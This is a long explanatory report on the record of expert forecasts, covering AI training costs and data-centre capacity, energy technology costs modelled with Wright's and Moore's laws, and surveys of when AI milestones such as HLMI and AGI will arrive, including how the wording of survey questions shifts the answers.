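These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The International Energy Agency put capacity at 36 gigawatts in 2024, so the experts expected it to grow 2.6-fold in six years, or about 17% a year. The difference between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant.

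The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. All three medians lie near the middle of the agency's range, and panelists who knew its projection may have stayed close to it. In the tournament, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts also ended closer together than they began, and both were probably too low. The panel's written reasons also show more disagreement than its medians do. Some panelists saw data centre construction as part of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies increase revenue greatly without hiring.

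Cottier and colleagues found that the power needs of the largest training clusters are growing 2.2-fold a year. The panel's forecast of 17% annual growth can be compatible with this for a while, because hyperscale data centres also do ordinary computing and serve AI models to users. A training run that drew 5 gigawatts in 2030 would use about 5% of the 92 gigawatts that the experts expected. The forecast therefore allows for a very large run, but it gives little indication of whether anyone will pay for one. To estimate a cost from it, an analyst would still need the share of capacity that goes to a single run, the run's length and the price of the chips.

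The question is much clearer than the one about training costs, since analysts can count data centres and estimate their power from permits and satellite images. They will be able to check the 2026 forecast soon after the year ends. The institute already thinks the panel's median expert has substantially underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but forecasts of construction may not be wrong in the same way, because construction depends on grid connections and building crews.

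### The missing test with insiders

Nobody appears to have published a study that asked AI developers' staff to estimate training costs. The tournament surveyed generalists and experts, but only a handful of the experts specialised in AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes industry leaders, but its fourth round covered data centres, company valuations, hiring and benchmarks. The tournament's poor results are therefore not evidence against asking insiders, and the mixed record of chief executives is weak evidence either way. The case for asking AI insiders still depends on the reactor study and on reasoning about what insiders know.

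In October 2022, some OpenAI employees knew that GPT-4's final training run had cost several times the $10 million at which costs had supposedly levelled off. This knowledge could have helped forecasters more with the growth rate than with the starting figure. In the eight-year example, correcting the starting figure from $35 million to $60 million changes the result by a factor of only 1.7. But GPT-4's cost also showed that costs were still rising, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $40 million in 2022, or about threefold a year. The tournament's forecasters went most wrong on the growth rate, and this one unpublished number would have undermined the main argument for low growth.

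By the same reasoning, the result depends heavily on which insiders take part. Google's largest published language model that year was PaLM, which the tournament's teams estimated cost about $10 million. An interviewer who could reach only people who had worked on PaLM might have heard detailed, accurate accounts of its cost and still concluded that training costs had stopped rising.

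## Experts against statistical models in energy technology

The 2022 tournament had only one question about AI training costs. Energy researchers have more data, because solar panels and wind turbines have observable costs and researchers were already asking experts to forecast them in 2007. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used these data to compare expert forecasts with those from statistical models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied only energy technologies, so anything their results suggest about AI is an inference.

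### Wright's law and Moore's law

The models use two simple rules. The first is Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It makes the cost of a unit depend on how many units the world has produced so far:

C = C₀ × (X ÷ X₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the cost today, X₀ is cumulative production today, X is cumulative production at the later date, and b sets how quickly cost falls. Analysts usually quote the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), which is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. For example, *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* uses a learning rate of 18% for one type of electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen. That rate corresponds to a b of about 0.29. If cumulative production grows from 1 gigawatt to 8, it doubles three times, and the cost falls to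 0.82³, or 55%, of its starting level.

The second rule is Moore's law. It began as an observation about computer chips, but forecasters use a general version in which cost falls by a fixed percentage r every year:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − r)^t

This is the compound-growth formula for AI training costs with a yearly factor below one.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every two years, an 18% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 9.4% fall per year. The forecasts diverge when growth changes. If factories stop expanding, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. But Wright's law also requires forecasting production, which can be as hard as forecasting cost.

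Neither formula gives a range by itself. A common way to get one is to assume that each year's change in the logarithm of cost equals the average past change plus a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of σ and the forecaster has m past changes to learn from, the standard deviation of the forecast error after t years is:

σ × √(t + t²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. Suppose costs typically stray about 15% from the trend in a year, and the median forecast for ten years ahead is $100.

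| Past yearly changes | 90% interval after ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 | $26–386 |
| 10 | $33–301 |
| 40 | $42–239 |

Experts usually give much narrower ranges than these. Diaz Anadon and colleagues studied nuclear experts who forecast costs about twenty years ahead, and the gap between their 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of the median. Even if the experts knew the trend exactly, the formula would give a range that narrow only if costs deviated from the trend by no more than about 5% in a typical year. The overruns on American nuclear plants in the 1960s and 1970s were far larger than that would allow.

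### The test against 2019 costs

Meng and colleagues compared elicited forecasts with forecasts from four models based on either cumulative production or time. They had both old elicitations and observed costs for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, alkaline electrolysers and proton exchange membrane electrolysers. They started the forecasts from various years, at most ten years before 2019, and checked whether the 2019 cost lay between each forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles.

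The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' medians were also closer to that cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies.

All the methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A model that assumes the past rate of change will continue can't predict such a change. Experts could have, since they can follow new policies and projects before these affect cost data, but for most of the technologies their forecasts missed by more than the models' did. This weakens the argument that experts are worth asking because they foresee breaks in a trend, although few of these experts can have known as much about coming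 policies as OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-5.

Six technologies are a small sample, and their errors are related, partly because a government that subsidises solar power often subsidises wind as well. The comparison also uses a single final year. If the errors for any two technologies have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for colleagues who share mistakes gives the six a worth of only about 1.7 independent ones. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a climate research centre where one member of the study team works, reports that the team did not think the result showed that models do better in all or most cases, partly because some of the elicited forecasts did contain the 2019 cost.

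The models may also have benefited from hindsight. By the time of the comparison, researchers knew that Wright's and Moore's laws had described many technologies well, whereas an expert in 2010 had to give a number without knowing which rule would succeed. However, two of the four authors, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, had spent years conducting and analysing elicitations, so they had little reason to favour the models.

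Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models predicted lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which manufacturers build from many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. The experts therefore seem to have expected technologies to differ less than their past records suggest. Nobody will know until 2030 whether they were right to do so.

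### The wind surveys

Wind power provides a second check on expert forecasts, with a much larger panel. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported the forecasts of 163 leading wind specialists surveyed in 2015. Over the next five years, costs fell far more than the specialists had predicted.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2020. They asked for the levelised cost, which spreads the whole cost of building and running a wind farm over the electricity it produces, excluding subsidies and grid connection costs. According to Berkeley Lab, the American national laboratory behind the surveys, experts gave a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for the levelised cost, and judged how it would depend on construction cost, running cost, output, project life and the cost of finance. The survey combined elicitation with some of the detail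 of a bottom-up estimate.

According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the 2020 panel expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. That would make them about 50% lower than the 2015 panel had predicted.

Experts could make a revision of that size without becoming much more optimistic about the rate of progress. Suppose the cost is $100 in 2015 and experts predict a 40% fall to $60 by 2050. If the cost drops to $50 by 2020 and a new panel again predicts a 40% fall by 2050, its forecast is $30, half of the old one. The actual 2020 panel cited both the recent cost reductions and further advances it expected.

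A trend model would have missed the drop too. Berkeley Lab estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate, and calls this a historical anomaly. Suppose the long-term rate was 15% and the recent one 40%. After one doubling of capacity, a forecaster using the old rate would expect a $100 cost to fall to $85, but it would fall to $60. The wind surveys show that experts can be badly wrong about a well-documented technology, but not that a model would have done better.

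Experts may also avoid forecasting large cost declines for social reasons. Gambhir, an energy researcher interviewed by Quartz, said that people who forecast an 80% fall in ten years risk ridicule, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Anonymous answers should reduce that pressure, though an expert may still dislike giving an interviewer a number that sounds foolish.

Published cost projections still tend to be too high for the fastest-improving technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies that found this for solar power and batteries. But experts' forecasts are sometimes too low. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. Yet by 2019, at least one of the two electrolyser types in the earlier comparison was already cheaper than forecast. The two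 results are compatible because the price of hydrogen also depends on the costs of electricity and finance.

### Interviews, employers and confidence

Elicited ranges have a poor record, which better interviews might improve. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, solar power, and carbon capture at power plants. They measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles divided by the median, then used regression to separate the effects of the interview, the expert and the technology.

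| Comparison | Difference in relative width | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| In person, against online or by post | 33% wider | Clear in every technology except electricity from biomass |
| Academics, against private sector | About 12% wider | Varies by technology |
| Public sector, against private sector | Wider | Statistically significant in only one of two pooled models |
| Europeans, against Americans | 12% narrower | Mostly from biofuels |

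Interviewing in person has the most consistent effect. The online and postal studies had already tried to reduce overconfidence with warnings, examples and interactive graphs, so the 33% is in addition to any effect these had. An interviewer can notice a hasty answer and ask what would have to happen for the cost to be lower. But the format varied between whole studies and was not randomly assigned to experts, and people who agree to a long interview may already take a broader view of uncertainty. Nemet and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend an experiment.

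In-person interviews widened the range by lowering the 10th percentile; they did not raise the 90th. Suppose an expert answering online gives a 10th percentile of $4,000 per kilowatt for a reactor, a median of $5,000 and a 90th percentile of $6,900. The range is 58% of the median. If an interview widens it by a third, all at the low end, the 10th percentile drops to about $3,000. A lower 10th percentile would help with solar or wind power, where costs fell faster than experts expected, but not with a reactor that ends up costing $10,000 per kilowatt.

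The difference between academics and industry experts is harder to interpret, partly because the measure divides the width of each expert's range by the median. Suppose an academic gives a median of $5,000 and an industry expert gives $6,600, which matches the average gap that Diaz Anadon and colleagues found among nuclear experts. If both ranges are $3,000 wide, the relative widths are 60% and 45%, so the academic looks less confident even though the ranges are equally wide in dollars. The accepted manuscript is also inconsistent about nuclear power. It attributes the differences between types of expert largely to the nuclear specialists, but later describes nuclear academics as less uncertain than their industry counterparts.

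Private-sector confidence would matter for AI, because most people with inside knowledge of training costs work for companies. The energy results are a reason to examine a laboratory employee's narrow range more closely, but they are too uneven to justify widening it by a fixed percentage. Nemet and colleagues recommend choosing experts from varied backgrounds and advise against favouring academics just because they give wider ranges.

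These results don't show which intervals were more accurate, because the forecasts are for 2030. But the elicited ranges that could be checked against 2019 costs missed them too often, so wider ranges would probably be better.

### When there is no trend to extrapolate

Statistical models did well for technologies with good cost records. A new technology such as the small modular reactor may have no cost data, and CMCC notes that experts are then often the only source of information.

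Even an old technology can have too little data to estimate a learning rate. Geothermal power plants, which use heat from underground, have existed since the early 1900s. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that researchers recommend data covering at least three doublings of capacity, but the dataset many of them used for geothermal power covers only 0.3. The two earlier global studies estimated rates between −29% and −100%. A negative rate means costs rise with experience, so at −100% they would double each time capacity doubled.

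The geothermal team compiled a list of all 514 plants built over seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. Their estimated rate was −20%, with a 90% interval from about −41% to −3%. Rates varied by country, from 18% in the United States to −53% in New Zealand, so a global average would mislead someone planning a plant in either country.

The learning rate also depends on the period chosen. The solar panels used in the electrolyser example had a learning rate of 32% between 2006 and 2020, but 25% over forty years. After five doublings, a $100 panel would cost $15 at the first rate and $24 at the second.

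*The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out a less obvious problem, deciding what counts as the same technology. Suppose the world has built 9 gigawatts of one type of electrolyser and 1 gigawatt of another, and then builds 7 more of each. If only experience with the second type lowers its cost, the relevant total grows from 1 gigawatt to 8, and at a learning rate of 18% the cost falls by 45%. If experience with either type counts equally, the relevant total grows from 10 gigawatts to 24, and the second type's cost falls by only 22%. The learning rate and the amount built are the same in both calculations. Someone who knows how the factories work has to judge how much the two types have in common, so the model still depends on expert judgement.

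But experts can also be far too hopeful when data are scarce. The International Energy Agency used elicitation in a 2024 report that projected geothermal cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. At the 34% learning rate that one study found for solar power, an 80% fall would require cumulative capacity to double almost four times, to about fifteen times today's level. At the American geothermal rate of 18%, it would require about eight doublings, to nearly 280 times today's level. A new type of plant starts from a small base, so its first doublings would come quickly if it learns mainly from its own production. Even so, the projection requires much faster learning than geothermal power has achieved so far.

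### Asking about complexity instead of cost

Sievert and colleagues combine expert judgement with past data. Experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, and past data then determine the cost trend. The geothermal team applied a similar approach to two emerging designs. Enhanced systems fracture hot rock so that water can flow through it, and closed-loop systems circulate fluid through sealed wells.

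Design complexity is how much the parts of a project depend on one another. Solar installations are simple in this sense, while a geothermal project needs many specialists who repeatedly revise each other's work. The need for customisation is how much a design must change from site to site. A solar panel works almost anywhere unchanged, whereas every underground reservoir has its own temperature, chemistry and rock.

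Once the analyst has found older technologies with similar ratings, they can use Wright's law to convert the range of those technologies' learning rates into a range of future costs. For example, if simple, standardised technologies have had learning rates of 20% to 34%, a $100 unit of that kind would cost between $29 and $51 after three doublings of cumulative production. If complex, customised technologies have had rates of −20% to 5%, a $100 unit would cost between $86 and $173 after the same growth in production.

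The ratings make disagreements easy to examine. If one expert rates drilling as highly customised and another does not, they can discuss which steps change from site to site.

The geothermal team combined this approach with 51 interviews, which also helped explain why costs had risen. Developers had used the best sites first, regulations varied by location, and drilling crews had local knowledge that was hard to pass on. The team concluded that the costs of the two new designs might fall faster with experience than those of conventional plants in some countries, but were unlikely to match the rapid global cost declines of other renewables. This conclusion is much less optimistic than the International Energy Agency's projection.

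The method still depends on a good choice of older technologies, and it can't predict a change that affects all of them at once. It did well on solar and wind power, but the costs of both fell. Testing it on a technology whose costs rose would better show whether the ratings can distinguish technologies with rising costs from those with falling costs.

### From falling unit costs to rising training costs

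The energy forecasts concern the cost of a standard unit, such as a kilowatt of capacity or a megawatt-hour of electricity. Developers keep making the largest AI training run bigger, so it isn't a standard unit. Its compute cost is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one, and only the price resembles the cost of a solar panel.

Suppose the price of an operation falls by 40% a year while the largest training run uses four times as many operations each year. The cost of the largest run then grows 2.4-fold a year, reaching 14 times the original after three years. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about chips, as energy experts were about solar and wind power, might expect the price to fall by only 20% a year. If that forecaster predicted the growth in operations correctly, they would forecast a 33-fold increase in cost, which is too high by a factor of 2.4. A forecaster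 who predicted the price correctly but expected operations only to double each year would forecast a 1.7-fold increase, which is too low by a factor of eight.

The number of operations depends on how much developers choose to spend, which learning rates don't help much to predict. Cheaper chips may even raise the cost of the largest run if developers buy many more of them. The price of a chip-hour or the cost of training a model of fixed ability would match the energy studies more closely.

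Experts' tendency to give narrow ranges is more likely to carry over to AI, because it appears across many subjects. The direction of their errors may not carry over, since the 2022 tournament's forecasts for the largest AI run were probably too low. Interviewers asking about the largest AI runs should therefore press hardest on why the cost could not be higher, because in-person interviews did not widen the upper end of the range in the energy studies.

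## Asking experts when AI milestones will arrive

Researchers who survey AI experts ask about dates far more often than about costs. Unlike a question about cost, a question about a date concerns an event that may never happen, but the expert still states a probability distribution. This is a curve that starts near zero today and never falls, and its height at 2040 is the probability that the event will have happened by then.

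An interviewer can find points on this curve with two forms of question. In the fixed-probability form, the expert sees three probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and says how many years it will take to reach each one. In the fixed-year form, the expert sees three dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gives the chance that the event will happen by each. In practice the two forms produce quite different dates, although someone with a definite curve in mind would describe the same curve either way.

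### How the form of the question changes the date

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 machine learning researchers, mostly collected in late 2019. The main question was when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. But researchers who were asked for the year when a given probability would be reached gave timelines 57% shorter than those who were asked for the probability by a given year.

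When Zhang and colleagues looked only at respondents' backgrounds, those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. When they added features of the survey to the analysis, only the form of the question significantly predicted the answers.

The research project AI Impacts has found the same effect in a series of larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 17 years away (roughly 2040) for the random half of respondents who received the fixed-probability form of the question, and 34 years away (roughly 2057) for the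 half who received the fixed-year form. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave the survey's best-known result, 2047.

The effect appears in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the median answers in the fixed-probability form were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one respondent gave exactly these answers, drawing straight lines between the points would convert them to the fixed-year form. For instance, 10 years is a third of the way from 5 to 20, so the chance of HLMI within 10 years would be a third of the way from 10% to 50%, or about 23%.

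| Years ahead | Chance implied by this respondent's answers | Median answer of people asked in the fixed-year form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

Converting in the other direction is harder. A respondent who gave the fixed-year medians puts the chance at 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, but has not said when it will reach 90%. If the line continues at the same slope, that happens after 80 years. If the chance that the milestone has not arrived instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion every 20 years, it takes about 136 years. The late part of a published curve therefore partly reflects the analyst's choice of formula.

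AI Impacts fits a curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses at least one of the three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that passed through every point barely changed the combined results, so curve fitting does not explain the gap between the two forms.

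Nobody has established what explains it. One possibility is that the fixed-probability form requires respondents to name a year by which the event is 90% likely, even if they doubt there is one. A sceptic can object only by entering a huge number. The mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, so a few people evidently did this. In the fixed-year form, a sceptic can write 0%. The dates and probabilities in the questions may also act as anchors.

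### Every task or every occupation

The description of the event can affect forecasts even more than the form of the question. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date researchers gave for machines being able to do all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date they gave for all tasks. When they gave the chance of each within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

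Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they list several differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked only when automation would be feasible.

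Adamczewski found that others had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the result for occupations. He combined the two and took the median across respondents instead of the mean. On this analysis, machines have a 20% chance of being able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends reporting a range like this instead of a single year. He also recommends showing how much the experts disagree, since the middle half of their estimates for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

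His combined figure gives two inconsistent answers equal weight, which may be wrong. The later date deserves more weight if considering particular jobs helps people notice real obstacles, but the earlier date does if it makes them dwell on the hardest cases. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking some people about the four jobs before asking them about tasks.

### The current forecasts

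AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so they don't reflect the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

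The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a similar question more recently. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose definition varies widely. Here it meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

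- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this happened.

| Group and date of answers | Event | 50% date |
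|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The condition in the last two rows makes the panel's dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, so the conditional 50% chance by 2050 becomes 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, overall. The conditional 75% chance by 2065 likewise becomes 60%. A straight line between these points puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. Combining medians is only approximate, because different people may have given the median answer to each question.

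The panel's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI, because its definition leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than a human, but the experts expected it later. This may be partly because the system must be on sale and most of the panel must agree about it, and partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers. A footnote to the institute's article also describes the milestone differently, as AI exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test of skill.

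Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. On that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. A poll of this size is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows why a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing how AGI was defined.

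The dates for HLMI have moved earlier over time, though not steadily. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about the same in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and to 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so part of any change could come from who replies. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning 49 researchers from the 2016 survey a second time. Their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could have been chance. In the LEAP panel, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, and the average rating rose in both groups.

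### A question about other people's answers

In the panel's first round, in 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The institute's report wrongly treated these predictions as the probability of each scenario, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

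A predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and another member, titotal, worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The post distinguishes three questions that the institute had mixed up: how likely progress is to be rapid, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of panelists will choose it. A footnote in the report described the second question, but respondents saw the third.

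A single belief leads to a different answer in each case. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. In titotal's example, the expert also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

For the question about shares, suppose the same expert expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 25% to choose it otherwise. The average expected share is:

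0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 25% = 39%

This is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it scored them by their absolute error, the best answer would be 25%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who believed 23% could therefore correctly answer 36%, 39% or 25%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the three passages in its report, as well as its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but the 23% is poor evidence of what the experts believed, because we don't know which question respondents thought they were answering. The text they read ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster has said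 that he misread it.

The institute asked the question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives a result to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question lets a stubborn expert report what others will conclude, separately from his own view. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so the error had little effect on them. titotal accepted that the error affected only one of 18 questions, and suggested asking for the probability directly and adding scorable questions about the panel.

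Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of 2032 for a reliable general household robot. Respondents who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have led them to think they should expect at least that much.

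The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over shares because respondents estimate the probability of a single event, a majority of the panel agreeing. But their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive but expects the panel to keep raising its standards could give the same answer as someone who doubts AGI is possible.

### Laboratory staff or outsiders

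Staff at the leading laboratories see systems and internal data before anyone else. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Employees with access to those figures could have followed this growth as it happened, but most of the panelists who answered in April and May could not.

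The large surveys probably miss many staff at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and these companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts researchers therefore think company staff are under-represented in the latest survey. The 2019 sample had a similar bias, because respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

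A laboratory's employees may own shares that gain value if investors expect powerful AI soon, while outsiders have less at stake. People who expect AI to advance quickly may also be more likely to join a laboratory, so employees' early dates could partly reflect beliefs they held before joining rather than what they have seen there. Academic researchers aren't a neutral sample either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

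Even people who work inside an AI company can misjudge what AI is doing now. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers this figure likely to be too high. People who use a tool every day can't easily tell how much they would have done without it.

Laboratory leaders expect much faster progress than most surveyed experts. The panel's first report contrasted its experts with laboratory leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with forecasts from August 2025, in which outside experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20%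 chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

The two groups' numbers are far apart partly because they answered different questions. A company could have a system capable of building its successor and still lack the chips to triple the growth rate. The outsiders also answered nine months earlier. To measure the disagreement properly, someone would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month.

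### How short-range forecasts have turned out

Researchers can settle part of this dispute by checking forecasts that look only a year or two ahead against what happened. Most of the evidence concerns benchmarks, standard sets of problems for testing AI systems.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks as well as training costs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that experts had assigned to the results reached by June 2025 on three of the benchmarks: 21.4% for MATH (competition mathematics problems), 25% for MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects), and 43.5% for QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). None of these is a bad miss by itself. The chance of all three results would be about 2% if they were independent, but faster progress in language models raises scores on all three benchmarks.

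The panel's forecasts for a coding benchmark proved wrong sooner. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what score the best AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute concluded from recent such results that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" the best systems' progress.

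One reader of that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. Solving two problems beyond those three is a smaller advance than the jump in the score suggests. The median forecast was still far too low, because the forecast was for the best score of a single system.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how many hours it takes a human expert, that the system completes 80% of the time. The longest on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Panelists predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026 and when a system would reach 8 hours.

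| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result passed the public's median and came within 20 minutes of the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. Both medians now look low, though they could still prove right if progress almost stopped.

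The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months, but reaching 8 hours by the middle of 2030 would then mean doubling only about once every three years. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, or they may have thought less carefully about the later date. The superforecasters' answers imply doubling about every 15 months after 2026.

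Biosecurity experts made a similar error. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a study of 46 such experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical capability until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

Experts came closer than superforecasters on the tournament's benchmarks, but the superforecasters' dates for the 8-hour horizon look more plausible so far, so neither group is clearly better at forecasting AI capabilities. There appears to be no published set of scored forecasts by laboratory staff. The other groups' errors make the laboratories' early dates somewhat more credible, but those dates could still be much too early even if the experts' dates are too late.

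### Why the long-range dates cannot be scored yet

The dates forecast for the most important AI milestones have not yet passed. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys about when human-level AI would arrive, the first from 1972, and the combined forecast in every one fell after 2030. Even when such a date passes, a single outcome will be weak evidence of how good the forecast was.

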